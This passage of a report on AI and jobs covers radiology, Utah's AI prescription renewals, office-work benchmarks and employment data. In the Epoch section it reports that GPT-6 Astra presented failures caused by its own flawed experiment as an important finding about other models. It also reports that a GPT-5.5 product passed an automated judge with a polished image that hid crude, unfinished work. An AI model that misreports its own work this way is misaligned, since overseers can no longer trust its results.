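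Users' inexperience is another possible explanation. In the ChatGPT trial, 14 of the 25 doctors in the AI group used language models less than once a month. Doctors who used them more often seemed to gain about five percentage points from ChatGPT, but the interval ran from a loss of 7 points to a gain of 16. Penda's experience is better evidence that people can learn to use AI advice, although the improvement came during about seven weeks of active coaching and monitoring.

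Using written cases could bias the results in either direction. People who only imagine a headache can't notice a symptom that the scenario leaves out, and they have less reason to take care than someone in pain. Real patients might describe their symptoms more fully, or be too frightened to. Doctors working from a written summary can't examine the patient, which takes away one of their main advantages over a model.

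Agarwal and colleagues propose dividing the cases between software and radiologists instead of always combining their opinions. In their calculation, software would decide the cases where its prediction was clear, and radiologists would read most of the others without seeing the prediction. Even if a missed diagnosis were extremely costly, radiologists would be needed for only about half of the cases. This would save about $4.90 of the $10 cost of having a radiologist read each X-ray, and the decisions would be better than those radiologists make now.

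ChestLink and Vara's software divide the work similarly. But the calculation covers one abnormality at a time, and a radiologist normally checks an X-ray for all of them. If the software gives a confident result for the lungs but not for the heart, someone still has to look at the image, so the real saving would be smaller. Radiologists might also behave differently once they knew they were seeing only the difficult cases.

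Dividing the work between AI and doctors would affect employment more than using AI to advise doctors has so far. The radiologists took slightly longer with AI, the doctors using ChatGPT were not significantly faster, and the typical consultation at Penda took 11 minutes with or without the tool. AI advice may improve care, but employers can't cut jobs if it doesn't save staff time.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

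Utah is trying to hand a whole task, renewing prescriptions, to AI. In January 2026 it announced a program with the company Doctronic. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) calls it the first state-approved program in the country to let AI legally take part in renewal decisions. The system can renew 192 drugs for long-term conditions such as diabetes, high blood pressure and depression, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). A licensed professional must already have prescribed the drug, and each renewal lasts 30, 60 or 90 days, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*.

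Renewing a prescription is much easier than diagnosing a new patient, because a professional has already chosen the treatment. Doctronic's earlier evidence, however, came from diagnosis and treatment decisions in urgent care. In a company study of video and phone consultations, the AI reached the same diagnosis as the clinician in four out of five cases and proposed a compatible treatment in 99%. According to Managed Healthcare Executive (2026), these results convinced the company's founders that the system could renew prescriptions safely, and impressed Utah's officials. But they provide little evidence about whether it would notice that a patient should stop taking a drug.

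The first results cover five months in which doctors still reviewed the AI's work. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. At those rates, the AI would recommend renewal for 720 of every 1,000 requests, and doctors would disagree with about 65 of those recommendations.

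Whether 65 is too many depends on how serious the objections were and how often two doctors would disagree about the same patients. The sample was small, and the reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors. If they saw the AI's recommendation before deciding, automation bias could also have raised agreement. Utah's AI office has started an independent review.

The pilot raises the same question about missing information as the experiments with doctors and patients. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (May 2026) examined whether the state should require the AI to have access to each patient's health record. Without the record, the system may depend on patients to mention a new diagnosis or another drug, and many of the British participants left out important details.

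Utah's Medical Licensing Board wrote to the AI office in April about the AI prescribing pilot, which had raised safety concerns from the start, according to ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot's renewal recommendations*. Clinicians responsible for medical licensing in the state said the program had blindsided them, according to Medical Economics' *Can AI safely renew your patients' prescriptions?* (2026).

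If the reviews go well and doctors stop checking each renewal, Doctronic will have replaced professionals at a real medical task. At the current rate, people would still have to handle the 28% of requests for which the AI doesn't recommend renewal. Most doctors would also save only a little time, because they probably spend just a small part of the week on renewals.

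## 2025 to 2026: models match experts on office tasks and are tried on whole jobs

Doctronic needed Utah's agreement before its software could take part in renewing prescriptions, but no state has to agree before software drafts a sales report or edits a video. If only licences and payment rules protected radiologists, office workers without such protection would start losing their jobs as soon as models could do the work.

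Researchers have tested models on professional work in two ways. Some give a model one well-described office task and compare the result with an expert's. Others give it a complete project, or a task from their own jobs, and judge whether a client or employer would accept the result. Models have done much worse on the second kind of test. In late 2025, GPT-5 had a success rate of 39% on a benchmark of the first kind and 1.7% on one of the second.

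### Single tasks from 44 occupations

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known benchmark of office work. It covers 44 occupations, including compliance officers, film editors and real estate brokers. OpenAI took the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP and picked the occupations in each that earn the most in total wages and consist mostly of computer work.

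Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned pieces of their own work into 1,320 tasks. Each task includes a request, the professional's finished product, and usually some reference files. The average task takes a professional about seven hours.

The published scores come from 220 of these tasks. For each comparison, an expert in the same occupation reads the request and ranks two or more unlabelled products, which takes over an hour. Each model attempted every task three times and three experts judged each attempt, so a model's score is based on 1,980 comparisons. The experts could sometimes guess which product came from a model. Grok, for example, occasionally referred to itself by name. The experts agreed with each other only 71% of the time.

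The headline score is the share of comparisons that the model wins or ties, meaning the expert prefers its work to the professional's or considers them equally good. Suppose a model's work is exactly as good as the professionals', and experts declare a tie in 10% of comparisons. The model then wins 45%, loses 45% and scores 55%. So a model that scores just above 50% can be slightly worse than the professionals.

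Scores have risen quickly. Win rates were 12.5% for GPT-4o and 39.0% for GPT-5, while Claude Opus 4.1, the best model in the first round, won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons. *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative* (Perrett, Elliott and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.2 later won or tied 74.9%. A model with that score loses about a quarter of its comparisons with professionals, so it wins more often than it loses unless about half are ties.

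Newer models also need fewer steps. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, found that GPT-6 Astra took 24 turns per GDPval task, compared with 60 for Claude Fable 5.1. By November 2026, OpenAI was advertising its latest models as "a new standard for professional work" (*Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*).

When other experts reviewed a sample of GPT-5's losses on GDPval, their most common verdict was that the work was acceptable but weaker than the professional's. They rated about 29% of the losses as bad or catastrophic, including about 3% as catastrophic, for example because the work insulted a customer or recommended fraud. GPT-5 lost about 60% of its comparisons, so nearly 2% of everything it produced would have been catastrophic if someone had used it unread. That figure matters more than the win rate to an employer considering whether to stop having a person review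 the work.

### Complete instructions and no second draft

Each GDPval request contains everything the model needs. At work, as Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge, people often have to find out what the task is and where the information is. To test how models handle missing context, the researchers cut the requests to an average of 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find a figure in the reference files. GPT-5 did worse on the shorter requests, mainly because it struggled to work out what was missing.

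The model also gets only one attempt, with no client or manager to comment on a draft. It doesn't have to decide whether the task is worth doing, because someone already has. The benchmark excludes tasks that depend on talking to other people, on a company's own software, or on knowledge that professionals rarely write down.

That last omission can matter a lot. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a benchmark of tax work from a company that sells training data, gives the example of Anna, who moved out of her condo in August 2024 and asks whether selling it in October 2026 or January 2027 would be better for tax. An AI agent (a model that works through a task in many steps, using software tools) correctly answered that either date would qualify for a tax break on up to $250,000 of profit. But it didn't mention, as a good accountant would have without being asked, that she would lose the tax break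 if the sale was delayed past about the end of August 2027.

Perrett and colleagues criticize benchmarks like GDPval more broadly. Models may have seen the questions or similar ones in training. Most benchmarks don't show whether a model would succeed again on the same task. They also count small and disastrous mistakes equally, although the disastrous ones matter more to a client.

These objections apply unevenly to GDPval. OpenAI has published the 220 tasks, so later models could have trained on them, which makes their scores harder to trust. The researchers did have each model attempt every task three times, and they graded the severity of GPT-5's failures, but the headline percentage doesn't reflect either.

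To measure reliability directly, Perrett and colleagues tested ChatGPT Codex 5.2 on a 2016 statistics competition. Contestants had written a single program to estimate the effect of a treatment in 7,700 datasets, working from a description because they couldn't see the data. The researchers gave the model the same description 20 times and ran each program it wrote.

Three of the 20 programs failed to run. Five more had extreme errors, and in two of those the typical error exceeded 100 billion standard deviations. An effect of 0.8 standard deviations counts as large. Eight programs did about as well as the middling human entries, and none matched the best. The human entries came from teams of statisticians with doctorates, nine in the original competition, and represented the state of the art ten years earlier.

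An analyst who ran one of the worst programs would immediately notice an estimate in the billions and fix it. The experiment is therefore a poor guide to what a statistician can achieve with the model's help, but a better one to what happens when nobody checks the output, which is the case that matters if AI is to replace the statistician. It also tested only one model, which has since been overtaken, on one kind of problem, so it can't show that GDPval's scores are wrong for the tasks GDPval contains.

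### Freelance projects that a client would accept

Freelance work is a natural test of whether AI can do a whole job, because the client wants a finished product. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) contains 240 projects, most of them from freelancers on the website Upwork. They include architectural plans, animated advertisements, product designs, computer games and data analysis. The professionals had spent an average of 28.9 hours on each project and charged an average of $633, although half cost $200 or less.

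An AI agent receives the client's brief and files. Three evaluators compare the agent's work with the professional's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least as good. The evaluators agreed more than 94% of the time, far more often than the GDPval graders, probably because most of the AI work was clearly inadequate.

The best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. Evaluators found poor quality in 45.6% of the AI submissions, missing parts in 35.7% and corrupted files in 17.6%. In one case, an agent delivered an eight-second video when the brief asked for eight minutes.

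The kind of work is a likely reason that GPT-5 scored so much lower here. Many of the projects require an agent to look at or listen to what it has made and correct it. Mazeika and colleagues trace many of the failures to agents that couldn't do this, especially in architecture, games and web design. The projects are also longer, but length doesn't seem to be the reason, because in later results models succeeded about as often on long projects as on short ones. A difference in standards doesn't explain the lower score either, since both benchmarks count products that are at least as good as a professional's.

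The choice of projects could bias the result in either direction. The researchers left out back-end programming because their website couldn't display it easily, and models are good at programming. They also left out projects that required teamwork or talking to the client, where models might have done worse.

Nine months later the best score was more than six times as high. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, from the research group that developed the index with the company Scale AI, gives these results for July 2026:

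| Model | Projects at least as good as the professional's |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| Best earlier result (Claude Opus 4.6) | 4.2% |

Some of the improvement came from the way the researchers ran the models, not from the models themselves. The agents now had more than 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours per project, and a second agent that criticised each draft until it approved one or the budget ran out. The gain is still real, because a company could use the same setup.

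The top score also comes from an incomplete test. American export controls interrupted the evaluation of Fable 5 after 218 of 240 projects, when its score was 16.1%, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report. Even if the model had failed all 22 remaining projects, it would still have ranked first with 14.6%.

Fable 5 had a budget of up to $150 per project, though it didn't always spend the full amount. If it did, a client who tried it on every project would pay about $950 for each acceptable product at its 15.8% success rate, more than the professionals' average fee. A client who knew in advance which projects suited the model would pay much less. Fable 5 could therefore take work from freelancers who specialise in those projects without affecting the rest.

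Clients can't yet leave the checking to another model. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it until it matched human evaluators on older models, but it then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's products, compared with the 6.3% that people accepted. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom, although the 3D model the picture was supposed to show was crude and unfinished. A judge has to open the 3D file to discover this, which requires skills with professional software that the agents lack.

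### Epoch AI tries to automate its own work

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, has tested models on its own staff's work. Its *How close is AI to taking my job* describes how one of the group's researchers, Anson Ho, picked three tasks in February 2026 and spent 30 to 60 minutes on each trying to get AI agents to do it. The agents failed all three, though Ho expected them to succeed by the end of the decade.

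Epoch then made this a regular trial with more tasks, including graphic design and planning research. Staff grade each result against the requirements they would set for an employee, and Epoch would hand over a task only if a model met all of them. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in October the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met an average of 65% of the requirements.

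Epoch would have rejected or sent back all of those results if an employee had submitted them. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and gave them too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced nothing. Astra then reported the failures as an important finding about those models. In another, Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's style but drew a chart too crowded to read. The models did better on well-defined work such as coding and data analysis.

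Hong and colleagues warn against reading 65% as two thirds of the way to automation, because the models may have met the easier requirements first. The share of finished work that an employer can use may also rise late and suddenly. If a task has 20 requirements and a model meets each one independently 90% of the time, it delivers a fully acceptable result in 12% of attempts. At 97% the figure is 54%, and at 99% it is 82%.

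Epoch has already partly automated one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable one on its first try. Epoch then removed that task from the trial, which was sensible but leaves only tasks that models still fail. A result of "no task passed" therefore doesn't mean that Epoch can't automate any of its work.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch tested six models in November and that, again, none met the employee standard on any task. Two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre, so an organisation that buys such analysis from contractors could consider switching to AI before one whose employees do it. In the research tasks, models reused existing ideas and stopped at their first attempt. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, so they would be poor judges of when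 to ask for help.

### Two models with the same index score

In the November trial, Claude Fable 5.2 met 82% of the requirements on average and GPT-6.2 Astra met 65%. Yet the two score about the same on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one number.

Models with different strengths can get the same combined score. Suppose one model scores 90 in mathematics and 70 in software, and another scores 70 and 90. Both average 80, but in a job that is one tenth mathematics and nine tenths software, the first would score 72 and the second 88. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 showed a milder version of this pattern. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the index and Fable 5.1 scored 164, but Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164 on software benchmarks alone.

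That can't be the whole explanation, because the earlier pair did equally well on Epoch's work in October. The index may also miss some of the skills the work requires. Benchmarks tend to contain tasks that researchers can grade easily, as Hong and colleagues point out, and developers sometimes train models with particular benchmarks in mind. Noticing which of ten findings matters is hard to grade, so a model could improve at it without gaining much on the index. Epoch's published scores fit this account but don't prove it, and one or two tasks can greatly change an average over only a few.

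Another test of professional work ranked the models differently. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) put GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and finance, although they considered it bad at software engineering. They criticise GDPval for choosing occupations by their share of the economy, since many tasks in those occupations aren't worth the price of the best models. That criticism is reasonable if the aim is to track the best models, but someone forecasting jobs needs to know each occupation's share of the economy. An employer who wants to know which model suits its work will probably learn more from a trial like Epoch's than from any of the rankings.

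### Work that AI has taken over

Software engineering is the clearest case of professionals handing over a central task. Claude wrote more than 90% of the code contributed at Anthropic in September 2026, according to the company's securities filing (Infobae, October 2026, *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September...*). Engineers there increasingly direct and review the work instead of writing code line by line. Anthropic makes Claude and employs people who know it well, so other companies have probably handed over less.

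Most of this code probably didn't replace code that people would have written. According to the same filing, each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day as in 2024, so at their 2024 pace the engineers would have written about 2% of it. Much of the extra code may be worth little, and AI-written programs can be needlessly long. But in these figures, productivity and output rose together, as they did in radiology when digital images replaced film. Some of the new code also speeds up AI research.

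Customer support has moved further towards replacing people. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced in February 2024 that its AI assistant was handling two thirds of its customer service chats, the work of 700 full-time agents. In 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said the focus on cost had lowered quality, and Klarna began to recruit human agents again. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied software that helped 5,172 support agents by suggesting replies, rather than replacing them. With the software, agents resolved 15% more problems per hour, so a company with a fixed number of problems would need about 13% fewer agent hours.

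*Lost in Translation* (Frey and Llanos-Paredes, 2025) compared American regions and found that the number of translators grew more slowly where people used Google Translate more. It estimated that employers would otherwise have created about 28,000 more translation jobs. Those regions may have differed in other ways, so the figure is uncertain.

Social media companies have automated much of content moderation, the removal of posts that break their rules. TikTok said in 2025 that automated systems found and took down more than 85% of the content it removed. That year the company put several hundred British jobs at risk. It planned to move some of the work to other offices and outside companies, so software didn't replace all of those moderators.

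The four kinds of work have several things in common that radiology lacks:

| Work | Can someone check it cheaply? | Are most mistakes tolerable? | Does the law require a licence? | Are the inputs digital? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Often, by running tests | Before release, yes | No | Yes |
| Customer support | Partly, because customers complain | Usually, a refund fixes them | Rarely | Yes |
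| Translation | Only with a reader of both languages | For a menu, yes; for a contract, no | Sometimes, for official documents | Yes |
| Content moderation | Partly, through users' appeals | Usually, one post matters little | No | Yes |
| Radiology | No, it takes a second reading or months of follow-up | No | Yes | The images are, the patient isn't |

It helps if the output is easy to check, but this doesn't seem to be essential. People who need a machine translation are often the least able to check it, yet many use one anyway because a clumsy sentence does little harm. It may therefore matter more that mistakes are tolerable and that the work doesn't require a licence. Comparing only cases where AI succeeded can't settle this, because people may still do other work that shares these features.

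Freelance projects are such a case. Most need no licence, the inputs are digital, a client can reject a bad design before it does harm, and the index's evaluators took only 11 minutes on average to judge a project. Agents still failed on at least 84% of the projects in July 2026. The features in the table determine how quickly employers can use a model only once it can do the work. Checking work products may also take longer as they improve. An expert needed 109 minutes on average to review a GDPval product that would have taken 404 minutes to make.

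### What has happened to employment

If models were replacing large numbers of office workers, national statistics should eventually show it. Three studies from 2026 looked for signs of this and found different results.

*No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, August 2026) found the largest effect. Among Americans aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. This gap between groups doesn't mean that 19% of these young workers lost their jobs, and the paper didn't find widespread displacement.

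In France, permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in occupations exposed to AI than in others since late 2022, according to the Banque de France's *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (October 2026). The bank found no discernible fall in total employment.

Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring. Youth hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI (Head Topics, *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*, November 2026).

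The French findings can be reconciled, because a fall in the hiring of young people could take years to show clearly in total employment. Suppose a company has 1,000 employees and replaces 100 of them every year, 30 with young people. If it hires a fifth fewer young people and changes nothing else, it ends the year with 994 employees. A drop that small might go unnoticed in total employment figures, even though young applicants would notice the reduced hiring.

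The Canadian result raises the question of whether AI caused the decline at all. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and technology companies, which employ many people in exposed occupations, cut back after hiring heavily during the pandemic. Both would have reduced the hiring of young people just as language models were spreading. Comparing exposed jobs with less exposed ones removes the effect of a general slowdown, but not of one that hit technology companies harder. The American and French gaps would be expected if AI were replacing junior work, but the Canadian data are a reason not to attribute every fall in youth hiring to it.

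AI could plausibly affect beginners first. A junior programmer or analyst often gets small, well-described tasks that a senior colleague checks, and these resemble the tasks in GDPval. Experienced staff do more of what GDPval leaves out, such as deciding what needs doing. If companies stop training beginners for this reason, they may later be short of experienced people, but no single company has much reason to prevent that shortage.

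Radiology has had no comparable fall in entry-level jobs, and American hospitals offered a record number of radiology training posts in 2026. Hospitals will need licensed radiologists, so they have a reason to keep training them, while a company can stop hiring junior analysts at any time.

### How typical radiology is

Gans treated radiology as a canary in a coal mine, whose survival should reassure people in other jobs. That argument holds only if radiologists were more exposed than other workers. In one respect they were, because their images are digital and software could read them early on. But a missed cancer can kill, American payment rules require a doctor's final reading, and an ageing population needs more and more scans. Translators have little of this protection, so the fact that radiologists still have jobs is weak evidence that translators' jobs are safe.

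Reading images is only part of a radiologist's work, and most occupations are similarly mixed. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, considers Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer, but adds that in most jobs, using a computer is one task among many.

Existing benchmarks test a small share of the tasks people do at work, so high scores don't show how well AI would do in most occupations. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* compares 29 AI benchmarks with the US government's list of occupations. Only 208 of 923 occupations had a task with at least five benchmark questions, and the benchmarks covered 924 of 18,797 tasks, about 5%. They covered 29 of 36 occupations in computing and mathematics but only 12 of 89 among healthcare practitioners. Mercor sells data for testing AI, so it has an interest in finding gaps, but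 only a very different count would change the conclusion that coverage is low.

Radiology is probably a good guide to other licensed work in which mistakes are dangerous and hard to spot, such as anaesthesia or structural engineering. What has already happened to support agents and translators is a better guide to their work. Accountants and lawyers are between the two, because the law reserves certain signatures and court appearances for licensed people, but not the drafts and spreadsheets that junior staff prepare for them.

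## How to read a capability score as a forecast of deployment

A law firm considering whether to have a model draft contracts instead of its junior staff can use benchmarks to get a rough idea of how often the drafts would be good enough. The firm also needs to know how long it would take someone to check each draft, which benchmark results rarely include.

### When handing over a task saves time

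Suppose that a task takes a person *H* hours, that checking a model's attempt takes *R* hours, and that a share *w* of the attempts are good enough to use. If an attempt isn't, the person does the task from scratch. The expected time is then

*R* + (1 − *w*)*H*,

which is less than *H* only if *R* is less than *wH*.

Whether a model that succeeds half the time on a seven-hour task saves time depends on how long its work takes to check. If checking takes one hour, the expected time is 1 + 3.5 = 4.5 hours, a saving of two and a half hours. The 3.5 hours reflects the one-in-two chance that the person has to do the task themselves. If checking takes four hours, the expected time with the same model is 7.5 hours, half an hour longer than doing the task without it.

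Patwardhan and colleagues did this calculation for GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of office tasks. The tasks took professionals an average of 404 minutes and reviewers took 109 minutes to check a model's product, so a model has to succeed more than 27% of the time to save any. The table shows how many times as fast as an unaided professional the work would go:

| Model | Attempts that beat the professional's | No checking | Check one attempt, redo failures | Keep trying until one succeeds |
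|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327 | 0.87 | 0.46 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161 | 1.08 | 1.28 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90 | 1.12 | 1.39 |

GPT-5 finishes a task 90 times as fast as a professional. But a professional who checks its work and redoes the failures saves only about 45 minutes on a task of nearly seven hours. With GPT-4o, the professional would lose time, and would lose more by having the model try again.

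These figures probably understate how much time GPT-5 could save, because they count an attempt as usable only if an expert preferred it to the professional's work. Many employers would accept something slightly worse. Experts rated only about 29% of the attempts that lost to the professional's work as bad or catastrophic. If an employer could use all the others, *w* would be just over 80% and the work would go about 2.2 times as fast. The time saved would then be more than half, compared with about a tenth under the stricter standard. The saving could also be larger because people can often repair a failed attempt instead of starting again.

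The calculation leaves out the harm from mistakes that the reviewer misses, as Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge. Let *m* be the share of tasks in which a serious mistake gets through, and *L* the hours of work lost to such a mistake. Handing over the task then saves time only if *R* + *mL* is less than *wH*. Nearly 2% of GPT-5's products would have been catastrophic if someone had used them unread. If reviewers caught three quarters of those, *m* would be about 0.5%, and the 45-minute saving would disappear if each missed mistake took more than about 150 hours to deal with. A lawsuit can easily take longer than that. However, professionals also make serious mistakes, so an employer should count only the additional ones that result from using AI.

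When checking is quick, even a model that usually fails can be worth trying. At Claude Fable 5's success rate of 15.8%, an attempt at a freelance project in the Remote Labor Index would save an average of 4.6 hours of work. Evaluators needed only 11 minutes to judge an attempt, though they could compare it with the professional's version, which a client wouldn't have. The obstacle is that running the model at the full budget costs more than an attempt saves on average in professionals' fees, which could change quickly if prices fall.

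### Whether real work trails the benchmarks by a fixed delay

An employer planning for 2030 cares less about today's scores than about how fast they will rise and whether results at work will rise with them. Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who also works at OpenAI, discusses both questions in *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics*.

Barak starts from estimates by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, of the longest software tasks each model can complete half the time. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a person. The length models can handle has doubled about every seven months, and possibly faster since 2024. Barak is sure that models do worse on real work, where instructions are vague and success is hard to measure, and calls the difference a "messiness tax". But he suspects that the tax reduces the length of task a model can handle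 by a constant factor, and doesn't change how fast that length grows.

Benchmarks can still forecast performance in real work, with a delay, if messy conditions reduce the length of task that models can complete by a constant factor. If that length doubles every *d* months and messy conditions multiply it by *c*, a number below 1, models reach any given length in real work *d* × log₂(1/*c*) months after they reach it on the benchmark. For example, if the length doubles every six months and messy conditions cut it to an eighth, the delay is 18 months.

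The best evidence for this pattern comes from METR's results at different levels of reliability. GPT-5 succeeded half the time on tasks that take people 2 hours 17 minutes, but it reached 80% reliability only on tasks of up to 26 minutes. The first length is about five times the second, a gap that would take 14 months to close if the length doubles every six months. METR found a similar doubling time at both levels, as we would expect if Barak's argument is right. But METR used the same well-defined tasks for both levels, so the results show that stricter standards cause a delay but don't test whether messy conditions do.

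METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) comes closer to a direct test. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 problems from open-source software projects, and automated tests grade each fix. METR asked four maintainers, who decide which changes go into a project, to review 296 fixes written by AI models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each fix. They also reviewed 47 human fixes that their projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them, so METR scaled the models' results so that 68% counted as 100%.

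On this scale, the maintainers' scores were 24 percentage points below the automated ones. The maintainers would not have accepted roughly half of the fixes that passed the tests. Their scores also rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the automated ones, but METR considers the evidence for this difference weak. The difference shrank to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR included only models that had been the best available at their release. In one of the three projects, the maintainers' scores rose faster than the automated ones.

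Even a clear difference in points per year wouldn't refute Barak, because scores usually follow an S-shaped curve. In this invented example, maintainers' approval follows the benchmark exactly one year behind:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score | 20% | 50% | 80% | 94% |
| Approval by maintainers | 6% | 20% | 50% | 80% |

The gap between the benchmark and approval widens in the first two years, when the benchmark gains 30 points and approval gains 14, but it shrinks again by year 4. The first two years alone could therefore suggest that real work was falling ever further behind. To test Barak's claim, researchers should measure how many months after the benchmark the maintainers' scores reach each level, which requires a longer series than METR's.

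The size of the gap METR found also depends on how people use the models. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, while human developers usually revise their work after a review. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems the maintainers found.

The sixfold rise in the best score on the Remote Labor Index also supports Barak, because it shows progress beyond short, tidy tasks.

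Barak also estimates how quickly automation could spread through a job. If the share of tasks longer than *T* hours is proportional to 1/*T*, each doubling of the task length that models can handle halves the share left for people. If that length doubles every six months, a job would go from 50% to 97% automated in two years. Barak calls this assumption "extremely aggressive" because it ignores how long people take to adopt a technology. He adds that the share of tasks that machines perform has grown slowly and steadily over the last 80 years.

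### Whether institutions set the pace

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), a Knight First Amendment Institute essay, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor focus mainly on how long people take to adopt a technology. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, turning them into products, and adopting the products. Benchmarks measure progress in methods, but economic effects depend on adoption, which they expect to take decades. A Carnegie Endowment paper on rival forecasts of AI's effect on work lists Narayanan and Kapoor among "the patient".

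Their main historical example is electricity. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, electric motors had little visible effect on productivity statistics. Factory owners gained little by swapping a steam engine for a motor. The large gains came when they rebuilt factories around the production line and changed how they hired, trained and organised workers.

An August 2024 survey found that 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. That survey is more than two years old, but more recent polling by Epoch AI, described in *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026), found that people who use AI at work still mostly use it for only part of a task.

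In *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) apply the argument to software engineering, which has few legal barriers and has adopted AI very quickly. They divide the work into deciding what to build, writing the code, and taking responsibility for what gets delivered. AI has greatly shortened only the writing. They cite a study of 100,000 developers in which coding agents led to eight times as many lines of code but only 30% more software releases.

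They also argue that companies exaggerate AI's part in layoffs. New York State asks companies that announce mass layoffs to tick a box if AI was a reason. By late May 2026, one company had ticked it, for 46 of about 25,000 workers. In a survey of more than 1,000 executives, 21% had made large staff cuts in anticipation of AI, but only 2% had made them because of AI they had already deployed.

Layoffs are a poor measure of substitution because a company can hire fewer people instead, as Narayanan and Kapoor point out. They cite an estimate by Federal Reserve economists that the number of American software engineers is still growing, but about 3 percentage points a year more slowly than it would have without AI. Over three years, that would add up to roughly 9% fewer engineers than otherwise, a large effect for a technology whose impact is supposed to take decades. The estimate leaves out self-employed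 engineers, so the true effect may be smaller.

Individual programmers have adopted coding agents within years rather than decades. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) reports that GitHub, the largest website for sharing code, gained 13.7 million developer accounts in one quarter, compared with an average of 5.9 million a quarter in 2023 and 2024. More than a million public files on the site now contain instructions for coding agents. According to the paper, these figures don't establish how much more usable software people produced, or that agents caused the increase.

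Barak and the two Princeton authors disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Barak is describing what models will be able to do in messy conditions, while Narayanan and Kapoor are describing when organisations will rearrange work around them. There could be a delay of 18 months for the first and of 20 years for the second. Researchers could tell which delay matters more by following the same kinds of task for several years:

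| What to measure | If messy work only delays the benchmark trend | If institutions set the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Share of AI products that employers would accept | Follows the benchmark at a steady interval | May do the same |
| Share of suitable tasks that staff hand over | Rises soon after acceptance does | Stays low for years |
| New companies compared with old ones | Similar once models are good enough | New companies far ahead |
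| Staff hours per finished product | Fall with each better model | Fall when companies reorganise |

Some data on the second row already exist. In *Economic Evaluations of Language Models*, Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2026) had language models simulate workers who use a chatbot for the tasks in the US government's list of occupations. They estimated that in 47% of occupations, current models could save substantial time on at least half of the tasks. But for 79% of the tasks with large predicted savings, people made little use of Claude. Apart from physical work, the main obstacles in the simulations were private data and companies' own software systems.

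This fits the view that institutions set the pace, but only weakly supports it. The savings come from simulations, so people may be avoiding AI for tasks where it wouldn't really help them. They may also be using another company's model.

### Why benchmarks forecast badly

Researchers build most benchmarks to compare models, and a test can do that well without resembling anybody's job. On a podcast from Epoch AI, Greg Burnham, who leads its benchmarking team, says that a high score is good evidence that a model can do tasks like those in the benchmark. People are wrong to expect more than that, and Burnham thinks GDPval's name encouraged this mistake, even though its tasks are self-contained and never tested whether AI could automate a job.

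Tom Adamczewski, a colleague who builds benchmarks, is less sure that careful reading solves the problem. He says that in 2020 he would have expected a model that scored 50% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions that people can't answer with a web search, to affect the economy far more than such models have. He suspects that long, complicated work may be inherently difficult to capture in a benchmark.

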